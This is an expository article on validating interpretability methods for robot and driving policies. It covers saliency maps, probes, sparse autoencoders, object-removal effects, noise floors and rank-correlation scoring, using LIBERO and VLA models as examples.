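# Physical tasks as ground truth for validating interpretability methods

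## What does it take to check an interpretability method?

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network uses when it produces an output. A trained network is a long chain of arithmetic with numbers set by an automatic fitting process, and reading those numbers directly reveals very little. Researchers have therefore built methods that summarise the computation in a form people can understand, such as a heat map over a photograph or a list of concepts active inside the network. These summaries can be wrong, and they are hard to check because there is no ground truth for the inner workings of a deep network, as Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*. Robots, driving models and simulated agents partly get around this problem because an experimenter can change something in the scene, run the model again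 and see whether its behaviour changes as the method predicted.

Suppose a robot arm is at a table that holds a bowl, a plate and a mug, with a poster on the wall behind. Someone types "put the bowl on the plate" and the arm does it. A researcher then computes a saliency map, which scores each patch of the camera image by how much it contributed to the arm's motion, and the bowl scores highest. The map would look right if the network had relied on seeing the bowl. It would look just as right if the network had learned to reach for a spot slightly left of the poster, where the bowl always stood during training, and the saliency method tended to highlight compact, shiny objects. Checking the method requires a way to tell these two cases apart.

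### From camera image to arm movement

The controller in this example is a policy, the field's word for a model that maps observations to actions. Many recent policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output motion. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, write the whole arrangement in one line:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid X_t)$$

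Here $X_t$ is the sequence of image patches and instruction words at time step $t$, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with learned weights $\theta$, and $a_t$ is the action drawn from the policy's distribution.

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open model of this kind with seven billion parameters. A vision encoder turns a 224-by-224-pixel image into a list of vectors, one per patch. A small projector network converts these into the kind of vector that a language model uses for words. The language model, Llama 2, processes patches and words together and predicts the next tokens, as it would when writing text. The developers divided each of the action's seven dimensions (shifting the hand, turning it, opening or closing the gripper) into 256 bins, and overwrote the 256 least used entries in Llama 2's vocabulary with those bins. For each action, the model produces one token per dimension, and software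 converts the tokens back into motion. It can do this about six times a second on a consumer graphics card. The model learned by imitating 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations.

The model in *π0.5* (2025) produces motion differently. It keeps a vision-language backbone but adds a smaller network, the action expert, which refines random noise into a block of 50 future commands. *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026) contrasts this design, which generates a continuous segment of control at once, with choosing from a vocabulary.

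Most of the methods below were developed on image classifiers, which have an obvious number to explain, such as the score for "dog". A policy has no such number, so the experimenter has to choose whether to explain the sideways part of one action, the whole action, a block of 50 actions or the success of the attempt. Two maps that disagree may both be correct because they explain different things. If the model starts from noise, the same image also gives somewhat different actions on two runs unless the experimenter fixes the noise.

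### What the methods compute

Attribution methods score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output, and a saliency map is an attribution drawn over an image. The cheapest kind uses gradients. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, reasoned that in a linear model the weight on a pixel is its importance, and that any network is roughly linear close to a given image. So they took the derivative of the class score $S$ with respect to each pixel:

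$$M_{ij} = \max_c \left| \frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{ijc}} \right|$$

where $I_{ijc}$ is the value of colour channel $c$ in row $i$ and column $j$. For the robot, $S$ could be the leftward part of the action. The map then shows where a tiny change in brightness would move the arm most. A vanished bowl is not a tiny change, and a network can respond hardly at all to small changes in an object's pixels while depending heavily on the object being there.

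Occlusion makes the change large. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), wanted to know whether a classifier used the object in a picture or only its surroundings, so they slid a grey square across the image and recorded the output at each position. When the square hid a Pomeranian's face but not the ball in the same photograph, the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball". For a policy the equivalent score of a region $R$ is

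$$s_R = \lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I_{\setminus R}) \rVert^2$$

with $\pi(I)$ the predicted action and $I_{\setminus R}$ the image with $R$ covered. *RISE* (2018) replaced the sliding square with many random masks. Zhang and colleagues do the same for VLA models: they blur random patches, measure the squared change in the action, and credit the change to whatever the mask hid. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, fitted 26 methods into this family and found that three choices distinguish them: how a method removes something, which model behaviour it watches, and how it boils the results down to one score per part. A grey square and a blur are two ways of removing the bowl, and nothing guarantees that they produce the same map.

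Attention maps come almost free, because a transformer computes attention weights anyway. At each layer it assigns every position $i$ a relevance score $e_i$ and turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}$$

The weights set how much each position contributes to the mixture that the layer passes on. Researchers working on text classifiers argued for years over whether the weights also show how important each position is to the prediction. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), compared attention with gradients and with the effect of deleting words. The measures often did not correlate, and a completely different set of weights could often give the same prediction. Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), altered the weights inside trained models and concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor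 of importance. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered that none of this rules attention out as an explanation, and proposed tests for when it can serve as one. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recounts the exchange. The same doubt applies to a bright patch in a VLA model's attention map.

Probes look inside the network. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some quantity, say whether the gripper is holding the bowl, from the network's internal activations $h$:

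$$\hat{c} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h + b)$$

Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$ and leaves the policy unchanged. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which linear probes recovered object attributes and spatial relations from OpenVLA's hidden layers. They also note the technique's weakness, which is that a network can contain information without using it to choose actions. The mug's position can probably be read from the activations too, but that alone wouldn't show that the policy uses it to move the arm.

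A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need a list of quantities in advance. It starts from the observation that a network represents far more things than a layer has coordinates, so that each coordinate mixes many of them. The SAE is a second, small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In a slightly condensed form of the notation that Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, use, the encoder computes how strongly each direction is active and the decoder adds the directions back together:

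$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i} a_i(x)\, u_i$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets most of the $a_i$ vanish. Each direction $u_i$, together with its strength $a_i$, is a feature. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i(x)$$

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, and the sum penalises having many features active at once, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Neither term includes the robot's actions.

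A person usually names a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and writing down what they share, for example "gripper near the bowl". The name is based on a correlation between the feature and a fact about the scene. To test whether the policy acts through the feature, researchers hold it at a chosen value while the policy runs and check whether the motion changes as they would expect from the name. Ahmed and colleagues use feature names to diagnose a gripper that closes short of the bowl. If the feature for an upcoming closure is on while the one for being near the bowl is off, they diagnose a premature decision to close rather than a misjudged position. This diagnosis depends on both names being accurate.

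Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) faced the same gap with individual neurons in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. They found neurons in VLA models that aligned with words such as "slow" and "up", but noted that this didn't prove a causal link to the robot's behaviour, so they set the neurons' values directly to test for one. An example in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* shows why such a test is needed. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the classifier's top convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but covering the wheel changed the classifier's output most.

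### Recorded frames and live runs

Suppose the researcher erases the mug from one stored camera frame and compares the policy's output before and after. This is an open-loop test because the inputs are fixed recordings and no arm moves. In a closed-loop test, the policy controls the arm, so each action changes the next image. One complete attempt is a rollout, and the share of rollouts that reach the goal is the success rate.

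Open-loop tests are easy to run and repeat, and they isolate a single decision. Zhang and colleagues score patches on recorded trajectories to separate the effect of a patch from the drift that builds up once two runs diverge. But open-loop scores can be a poor guide to behaviour. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the version of a policy with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations could perform 50 to 100% worse on the robot than the best version. A survey of driving models, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), attributes such disagreements to structural causes. A live policy's actions lead it into situations that the expert's recordings may not contain. Open-loop error often penalises good alternatives, such as passing an obstacle on the other side. Recorded traffic doesn't react to the policy, and the details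 of the controller and the simulator affect only live runs.

*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) compares robot manipulation policies and finds that those that looked most robust to errors in their readings on recorded inputs were the most fragile in live runs. Across 16 policies that generate actions by diffusion, a lower open-loop sensitivity score went with lower success even when the readings were perfect (rank correlation 0.93). With a curve calibrated on other policies' rollouts, the score still predicted how often a new policy would succeed, but low sensitivity had to be read as a sign of fragility rather than robustness.

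An explanation based on predicted actions can overstate or understate how much an input matters to the task. Erasing the mug might shift every predicted action by two millimetres, and the arm might correct the error at each step and still succeed. Or the shift might come at the moment of grasping, and the arm might lose the bowl. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) argues on similar grounds that showing when a policy needs an input requires changing the actual inputs and following the effects through the closed loop.

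That takes many comparable attempts, which is why so much of this work happens in simulation. A standard choice is *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark originally built to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. Each task has a description file that lists the objects, their placement and their starting state, and states the goal as logical conditions such as On(bowl, plate). The simulation ends when every condition is true. An experimenter therefore knows each object's identity and position, can leave the mug out of the file, and doesn't need a human to judge each attempt. The original benchmark has 130 tasks, but a common setup, used in *GIFT* (2026), runs 40 tasks in four suites, with 50 rollouts per task. If a policy succeeds 80% of the time, the difference in success rate between two batches of 50 has a standard error of about eight percentage points,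 so a five-point drop on one task after the mug is removed may be due to chance.

Every task in the LIBERO-Spatial suite is to put a bowl on a plate, but the scene holds two identical bowls that differ only in their location or their relation to other objects. A map that highlights "the bowl" may therefore be highlighting the wrong one. A good policy also has to use the surroundings to pick the right bowl, so it would be wrong to expect the map to highlight only the bowl. LIBERO provides ground truth about the scene and the outcome but not about the policy, because On(bowl, plate) is true whether the arm found the bowl by sight or went to a spot where bowls usually stand.

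### Faithful or merely plausible

Judging the bowl map by eye tests its plausibility, when the property that needs testing is its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would get better at spotting the model's mistakes, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

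Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so it is always possible to find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. That question remains open, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers still assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can produce different results across tasks and models.

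A popular test of saliency maps, the pointing game, measures something closer to plausibility. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced it for image classifiers. They name an object category present in the picture, find the brightest point of the map, and count a hit if the point lies on an object of that category:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{\#\text{Hits}}{\#\text{Hits} + \#\text{Misses}}$$

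They compute this for each category and average the results. On one of their two photograph collections, a rule that ignores the classifier and always points at the centre of the picture scores 69.5%, because photographers tend to centre things. The best map there scored 85.1%. On a harder subset, with smaller objects and at least one distracting category, the centre rule drops to 42.6%. In a more telling case, which they list as a failure, the map for "sink" highlighted the faucet, since faucets and sinks usually appear together. If the classifier did recognise sinks by their faucets, the map was correct even though it counted as a miss in the game.

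These researchers mainly wanted maps that locate objects, and the scoring suits that purpose. It became a problem when others used the game to test whether a map explains a model. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) object in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* that this confuses the correctness of the explanation with the correctness of the model. A network might identify a baseball bat from the hitter and the glove, in which case a faithful map should not highlight the bat. Detecting such reliance is one of the main reasons to draw saliency maps, but the game penalises maps that reveal it. In the robot example, if the policy steers by the poster, a faithful map scores a miss, while a misleading map that favours bowls scores a hit.

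### Three meanings of "ground truth"

The pointing game relies on one sense of "ground truth", human expectation. A person marks the bowl, the plate and the gripper as relevant and the rest of the image as irrelevant. These labels describe the task but don't show what the policy uses. They can still be informative when combined with other evidence. In *Embodied Interpretability*, Zhang and colleagues divide the image into the robot, the task-relevant objects with their supports, and nuisance regions such as wall colour. They then compute what fraction of the most influential patches falls in the nuisance regions. A high fraction could mean that the policy is flawed or that the influence scores are wrong, and telling which requires separate evidence about the policy or the scores.

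Another way to check an interpretability method is to compare its output with the measured effect of an intervention. For example, researchers can remove a poster from the scene, run the policy again and record what changes. This test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about what a good policy should look at, and it suits physical tasks because objects are natural things to remove. For image classifiers, Duan and colleagues describe the usual version, which deletes the pixels that a map ranks as most important and measures how far accuracy falls.

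The measurement doesn't show why the output changed. The network may have responded to the missing object or to the grey patch in its place, which resembles nothing in its training data. A null result is also ambiguous. If the poster and a table edge both indicate the bowl's position, removing either one may not change the output, even though the policy uses both. Checking an occlusion map this way can also be circular, because the map is itself a table of measured effects. Covering the same regions with the same grey square mostly repeats the measurements that produced the map.

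Training a model to rely on a planted cue removes the need to guess what it relies on. Kim and colleagues generated small black images containing a letter, a large box and a small box in 12 combinations. In one setting, they labelled an image positive only if both boxes were present, regardless of the letter. They then tested the trained network on new samples of every combination, including groups that differed in a single object. Its accuracy was near-perfect throughout, which showed that its answer depended on the boxes and not on the letter. A map for an image with both boxes should therefore highlight the boxes, and a map that highlights the letter is wrong even if it looks sensible. A robotic version might use demonstrations in which the poster's colour determines which of two bowls to fetch.

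Planting a cue makes a task less realistic. A method that finds the planted cue may still miss the subtler ones that a policy picks up from ordinary demonstrations, and a method that fails on white boxes might do better on kitchen scenes. The guarantee also covers only the combinations that the experimenters tested, and it concerns the link from input to output. We know that the action depends on the poster's colour, but not which of the thousands of directions inside the network carries that colour, so the task checks a saliency map more directly than it checks a probe or an SAE feature.

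## What can removing an object show about what a model uses?

Experimenters can plant a cue only if they control the training. For a policy that someone else trained, the usual check is to remove an object and measure what changes, which could be the arm's next movement, its planned path or whether the task gets done. These measures can give different answers.

### Measuring the change

Let $I$ be the camera image and $I^{-o}$ the same scene without object $o$. The removal effect of $o$ is the distance between the policy's outputs for the two. For a single action:

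$$E_o = \lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I^{-o}) \rVert$$

This has the same form as the occlusion score, except that an object is removed instead of a region being covered. It is hard to produce $I^{-o}$ without leaving traces of the edit. The distance also depends on the choice of units, because OpenVLA's actions combine shifts of the hand in metres, rotations in radians and a gripper command. The experimenter has to rescale the dimensions or report them separately. Otherwise, a badly timed gripper command may barely change the distance, even though it can ruin a grasp.

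Driving models usually output a path. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, measure removal effects for Alpamayo 1, a driving model that draws $K$ random sample paths for each scene. They average the samples into one mean path $\bar{p}$ with $T$ waypoints and compare the mean paths with and without the object:

$$\text{AD} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \bar{p}_t^{\,-o} - \bar{p}_t \rVert, \qquad \text{FD} = \lVert \bar{p}_T^{\,-o} - \bar{p}_T \rVert$$

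AD is the average gap along the path, and FD is the gap at its end. Both use the mean of the $K$ sampled paths instead of the best sample, which is the usual choice in path prediction, because one sample could land close to the original path by luck. But averaging can hide a change. Suppose the car passes a parked van on the left in half the samples and on the right in the other half, so that the mean path runs straight through the van. If every sample goes straight once the van is removed, the mean path stays the same and AD is zero, even though every sample has changed.

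In closed loop, the natural measure is the drop in success rate (SR):

$$\Delta \text{SR}_o = \text{SR} - \text{SR}^{-o}$$

Removing an object can show whether a policy uses the sight of it only if the task can be done without that object, as with a poster or a mug. No policy can put a bowl on a plate without the bowl, so removing it reduces success to zero whether or not the policy ever used the sight of the bowl.

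Even there, success depends on both the policy's first reaction and everything that follows. If the first movement changes, the next image differs because the mug is missing and because the arm is somewhere else. Removing the mug also removes an obstacle the arm could knock over, so success can rise even if the policy never used information about the mug. A simulator can separate these effects by leaving the mug out of the rendered image but keeping it in the physics.

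It also helps to record which object the arm goes for first, because the success rate alone doesn't distinguish failed grasps from wrong choices. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) records this for π0.5 in a scene with a Coke, a Sprite and a Fanta. Told to pick up the Fanta, the robot went for it in nine of ten trials, succeeding in six and failing the grasp in three. In the remaining trial it picked up the Coke.

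### The noise floor

To interpret an effect of 0.3, we need to know how large an effect to expect when nothing relevant has changed. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) explains why this baseline isn't zero. A neural network's output depends on all its inputs, so any change to the image alters the output at least slightly. The hypothesis that an object has no effect is therefore always false, and it is more useful to test whether the effect exceeds the baseline.

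Some of the variation between runs comes from the policy, which starts from random noise set by a seed. An experimenter can measure this part by running the unedited scene under many seeds, and can remove most of it from the comparison by using the same seed with and without the object. But two runs on the same unedited image with the same seed should then agree exactly, so the noise floor appears to be zero and any edit will exceed it. A fairer floor is the change caused by a sham edit, such as cutting out and refilling a mug-sized patch of bare table.

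Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, use a sham edit for text. The driving models they study write out their reasoning before producing a path. The researchers change the meaning of the text, measure how far the path moves, and subtract the movement that a mere paraphrase causes in the same scene with the same seed:

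$$\Delta_T = d_T - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

In the model ORION, reversing the stated decision moved the path no more than paraphrasing it did. Without subtracting the paraphrase's effect, one could have mistaken that movement for evidence that ORION acts on its stated reasons. Manalu and colleagues also blank the cameras as a reference for a large effect. Across their four models, the largest effect of changing the meaning was 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

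Success rates have a floor too, set by the chance differences between batches of rollouts.

The number of objects matters as well. If an experimenter tests 20 irrelevant objects and accepts a 5% risk of error on each, one of them will on average appear to matter. Burns and colleagues handle this with standard statistics. They fill each region of an image $K$ times with different plausible content and count how often the model's output $\tilde{t}_k$ for a filled image is at least as high as the original output $t$:

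$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{k : \tilde{t}_k \geq t\}}{K + 1}$$

A low $\hat{p}$ means the original content raised the output more than chance fillings did. A correction for the number of regions limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. A faster version, using one filling per region, picked out 72 of 222 hand-drawn regions in 50 photographs. The limit was 20%, which would allow about 14 of the 72 to be false.

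One of their photographs shows two impalas. Replacing the right-hand animal lowered the classifier's probability for "impala" from 0.904 to 0.307, while replacing the left-hand one lowered it only to 0.898. LIME, a popular attribution method that fits a simple linear model around the input, had highlighted only the left-hand animal. Nobody could have spotted the mistake from the map, since an impala is a sensible thing to highlight. The same error could easily occur in LIBERO-Spatial, which has two identical bowls.

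### Scoring a map against the removals

Once the removal effects are known, a saliency map can be checked against them. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) do this for image classifiers in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They first train the classifier on images with missing patches so that it is used to deletions. They then divide an image into 16 patches and add up the map's scores within each patch. Finally, they delete the patches one at a time, record how far the class score falls each time, and compute the rank correlation between these drops and the patches' total map scores.

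For a robot, objects take the place of patches. If $M_{ij}$ is the map's score at pixel $(i,j)$, the total for an object and Spearman's rank correlation (when there are no ties) are

$$A_o = \sum_{(i,j) \in o} M_{ij}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_o (r_o - q_o)^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $r_o$ is the object's rank by $A_o$, $q_o$ is its rank by removal effect, and $n$ is the number of objects. A value of 1 means that the orders agree and −1 that they are reversed.

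The numbers in this example are invented. The removal effects are in millimetres of hand movement, and the other columns give each object's share of each map's total.

| Object | Removal effect | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 6.0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Plate | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Poster | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Mug | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Map B has the objects in the right order and scores 1.0. Map A has the mug second when it should be last, which pushes the plate and the poster down one place each. The squared rank differences are 0, 1, 1 and 4, so $\rho = 1 - 36/60 = 0.4$. This policy responds to the poster on the wall, and map B reflects that, though map A may well look better to a person because it doesn't highlight the poster.

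Now suppose the noise floor is 0.5. The mug's effect of 0.3 is below it, so there is no evidence that the policy responds to the mug, and nothing supports the quarter of its total that map A assigns there. The comparison between the maps also becomes fragile, because map B's whole advantage depends on the order of two small effects. If noise lowered the poster's effect by 0.4 and raised the mug's by 0.4, the two would swap ranks and both maps would score 0.8. More seeds would help settle the order. When several objects have effects below the floor, they should share a rank because their order is arbitrary.

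The score from a single scene is weak evidence. Of the 24 possible orders of four objects, nine score 0.4 or higher, so a map that ranked the objects at random would match or beat map A more than a third of the time. Averages over many scenes are more informative, and they can be low. Hesse and colleagues tested 23 attribution methods on ImageNet photographs. For a standard classifier, the best of the methods that work on any model averaged about 0.25. BagNet-33, a classifier designed to be easy to explain, reached 0.80 with its built-in explanations.

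Object size can bias the result. Large objects collect more of a map's total because they cover more pixels, and in the driving scenes of Panda and colleagues they also tended to have larger removal effects, with a rank correlation of 0.22. A map that gave every pixel the same value would rank objects by size, so it could earn a positive score while containing no information about the model. Such a map makes a good baseline, much as the centre rule does in the pointing game.

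The sign of the effect also matters. Deleting a patch can raise or lower a class score, and attributions can be positive or negative accordingly. The best method in the test by Hesse and colleagues, a form of integrated gradients, scored 0.255 with signs and 0.125 without them. A removal effect defined as a distance has no sign. If half of the bowl makes the arm move left and the other half makes it move right, the signed scores may cancel when added, even though the arm depends heavily on the bowl. It would be safer to explain one direction of movement at a time and measure the removal effect in the same direction.

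### Two red lights

Suppose a driving model stops whenever it detects at least one red light, and the junction has two. Removing one light doesn't change the model's decision, but removing both does. A ranking by single removals therefore puts both lights at the bottom, with irrelevant objects such as trees, and a map that correctly highlights the lights gets a poor score. Panda and colleagues mention this kind of scene, with a person on the crossing as a third reason to stop, and see it as a basic limit of removing one object at a time.

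*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the problem to a puzzle in the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so checking whether the bottle would still have shattered without each rock identifies neither as a cause. In another version, Suzy's rock hits first, and Billy's would have shattered the bottle if hers had missed. Networks can contain such backups, and an experimenter finds them by removing the main cause and retesting everything else while it is still removed.

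Removing objects jointly reveals the lights' role, but somebody has to think of the right pair. Shapley values offer a systematic alternative. Let $D$ be the set of $d$ objects and $u(S)$ the model's output when only the objects in $S$ are present. In the form that Covert and colleagues give, the value of object $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big( u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S) \big)$$

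This amounts to adding the objects to an empty scene one at a time, crediting each with the change it causes, and averaging over all orders. The first red light added stops the car and gets a credit of 1, and the second gets 0. Each light therefore averages ½, and the trees get 0. The values always add up to the difference between the full scene and the empty one.

Shapley values lose something too. Compare the first model with one that stops only if both lights are visible:

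| Model's rule | Effect of removing one light | Effect of removing both | Shapley value of each light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if either light is visible | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Stop only if both are visible | 1 | 1 | ½ |

The two models have identical Shapley values but would behave very differently at a junction where one light has failed. Comparing the results of single and joint removals distinguishes them.

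The other drawback is the amount of computation. Removing objects one at a time takes one extra run per object, while exact Shapley values need all $2^d$ combinations of $d$ objects. The scenes used by Panda and colleagues contain between 6 and 32 detected objects. A scene with 32 objects has 496 pairs to remove but more than four billion combinations, so in practice researchers sample the combinations. Many combinations also leave the street nearly empty, and such scenes may be unlike anything in the training data.

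Mueller recommends adding causes as well as removing them. If adding one red light to an otherwise clear junction makes the car stop, one light is enough, regardless of what removing objects one at a time showed. In a simulator, adding an object is about as easy as leaving one out.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated the pure Suzy-and-Billy case inside a large language model. Contributions in these models usually add up, so each removal has at least a small effect. Hesse and colleagues accept that deleting one part at a time treats the parts of an image as independent, but they argue that every explanation simplifies and no single simplification is the correct one. That defence is reasonable for photographs of dogs but weaker for roads, where engineers duplicate signals on purpose.

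### When the test repeats the method

An occlusion map will get a perfect score for any model if the test covers the same regions with the same grey square used to make the map. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that any test that edits the input and records the change has the same problem, because the test is itself an attribution method. It therefore measures how similar two methods are, not whether either is faithful.

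Ju and colleagues showed that they could make any of three attribution methods score highest on the same classifier by changing how the test edited the input. The classifier labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Leave-one-out deletes a word and records the change, Marg averages over plausible replacements for the word, and HEDGE replaces the surrounding words with padding. When the test deleted the top-ranked words, leave-one-out scored highest with 0.541, against 0.477 for Marg and 0.466 for HEDGE. When the test replaced those words with plausible ones, Marg scored highest with 0.391, against 0.378 for leave-one-out and 0.324 for HEDGE. Ju and colleagues then designed a test that replaced the words ranked as unimportant with padding, and HEDGE scored highest with 0.978.

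They conclude that researchers should not use such tests to rank methods at all. That seems too strong for physical tasks. Whether a car would still brake if the pedestrian were not there is worth knowing in itself, and the removal effect measures this directly. Predicting that effect is good evidence for a gradient map, because computing the map involves no removal. The same score is weaker evidence for an occlusion map, especially when the map's edit closely resembles the test's. Leaving the mug out of the simulator's scene file is at least a different operation from painting a grey square over it, so if the two give similar results, the square is a fair stand-in for absence. A ranking of methods is more reliable if it holds across several kinds of edit.

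### Four different claims

"The model uses the mug" can mean at least four things.

It can mean that the mug is relevant to the task. That follows from the instructions and the scene, and no experiment on the policy would be evidence for or against it.

Saying that a policy uses a mug can mean that it responds to the mug, so its output would be different without it. Removing the mug tests only this claim, and the result holds only for that particular scene, with the other objects in place and whatever now fills the gap. A large effect doesn't show that the policy treats the mug as a mug, because it might respond the same way to any white blob in that spot.

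Saying that a policy "uses" a mug can mean that it represents the mug, so that its activations carry information about it, which is what a probe tests. Internal measurements by Panda and colleagues suggest that removing an object can change a model's representation without much change in its response, or the reverse. They recorded how much each removal changed the activations that pass from Alpamayo 1's language model to the network that generates the path, and how much it changed the path's accuracy against the human driver's actual route. In about 17% of cases, the internal change was above its median and the change in accuracy was below its median, and in another 17% the reverse was true. Because the cut-offs were medians rather than noise floors, an internal change below the median may still be real. The path may also have depended on activations elsewhere in the model.

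Finally, it can mean that a particular internal part, such as an SAE feature, carries the response. To test that, researchers have to intervene inside the network. In activation patching, which Mueller describes for language models, they would run the scene without the mug and save one component's activation, then run the scene with the mug and overwrite that component's activation with the saved value. If the arm moves as though the mug were missing, the component carries at least part of the response.

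Showing that A causes B and that B causes C doesn't show that A causes C. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking caused him to survive, but the boulder did not cause him to survive. Similarly, suppose a robot arm is carrying a bowl to a plate and a mug is in the way. The mug activates an "obstacle" feature, the feature bends the arm's path around the mug, and the bowl reaches the plate. Without the mug, the arm goes straight and the bowl still reaches the plate, so removing the mug has no effect on the success rate. But if the feature is set to zero while the mug is still there, the arm hits the mug.

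## How should an object be taken out of a scene?

Most of these tests need a picture of the same table without the mug. Something has to fill the mug's pixels, and the policy will respond to whatever that is. An experimenter can paint a grey square over the mug, use a generative model to fill in the table behind it, leave the mug out of a simulator's scene file, or pick it up off the real table, but each method changes something besides the mug.

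### Patches, blurs and missing tokens

The simplest fill is a flat colour. *REVEX* (2024), a framework for explaining video classifiers, lists the usual choices: black in RISE, grey in the original occlusion test, and the region's own average colour in LIME. Blurring keeps the region closer to its surroundings and, according to *IBO* (2024), which compares fills for microscope images of tissue, produces fewer unnatural artefacts than black. But a blurred mug is still a pale smudge of the same size in the same place, so a policy that only has to steer around the mug may perform as well as before.

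Flat patches used to cover parts of an image can themselves change a network's prediction. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small squares of ImageNet photographs and fed them to ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier. The network classified a photograph of a flatworm as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were missing. Across the dataset, its predictions shifted towards mazes, crosswords and cartons. Blacking out the least relevant squares first also changed its predictions quickly, and once a quarter of the image was gone, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the picture.

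Covering part of a photograph with black squares creates a distribution-shift problem. The classifier learned from intact photographs, so a change in its output may be a reaction to the squares and not to the loss of what they hide. This undermines both the saliency maps made by covering regions and the tests that grade maps that way. Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps for ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, and the top regions agreed across colours barely more than those of random maps would. When they blacked out the regions that a map ranked highest, the network's answer changed at about the same rate whether the map was random or came from the network itself, a retrained copy or a different kind of network. *Inpainting the Gaps* (2024) shows a related problem, in which saliency maps computed on masked images concentrate on the masked pixels.

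Vision transformers process an image as a list of patches, each labelled with its position, so an experimenter can delete patches instead of painting over them. When Jain and colleagues did this, a small vision transformer's predictions mostly stayed the same, and its own LIME maps now clearly beat random ones in the flipping test. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends the technique for the same reason. OpenVLA's vision encoder also works on patches, so in principle an experimenter could delete the ones that show the mug.

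Deleting patches, though, tests whether the policy can do without those pixels, which is a slightly different question from what it would do if the mug were gone. A missing patch carries no information about that part of the table, whereas a picture of bare wood shows that nothing is there. Similarly, a careful driver should slow down when a blind spot covers a pedestrian crossing, but need not when the crossing is visibly empty. It is also unclear whether classifiers' robustness to deleted patches carries over to a language model that has received the same number of patches in every training example.

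### Retraining, and what it costs

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argued in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that a fill colour is uninformative only if the network has learned to treat it that way. Their test, ROAR (Remove and Retrain), uses an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, then replaces the top fraction with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy means the method was better at finding the informative pixels.

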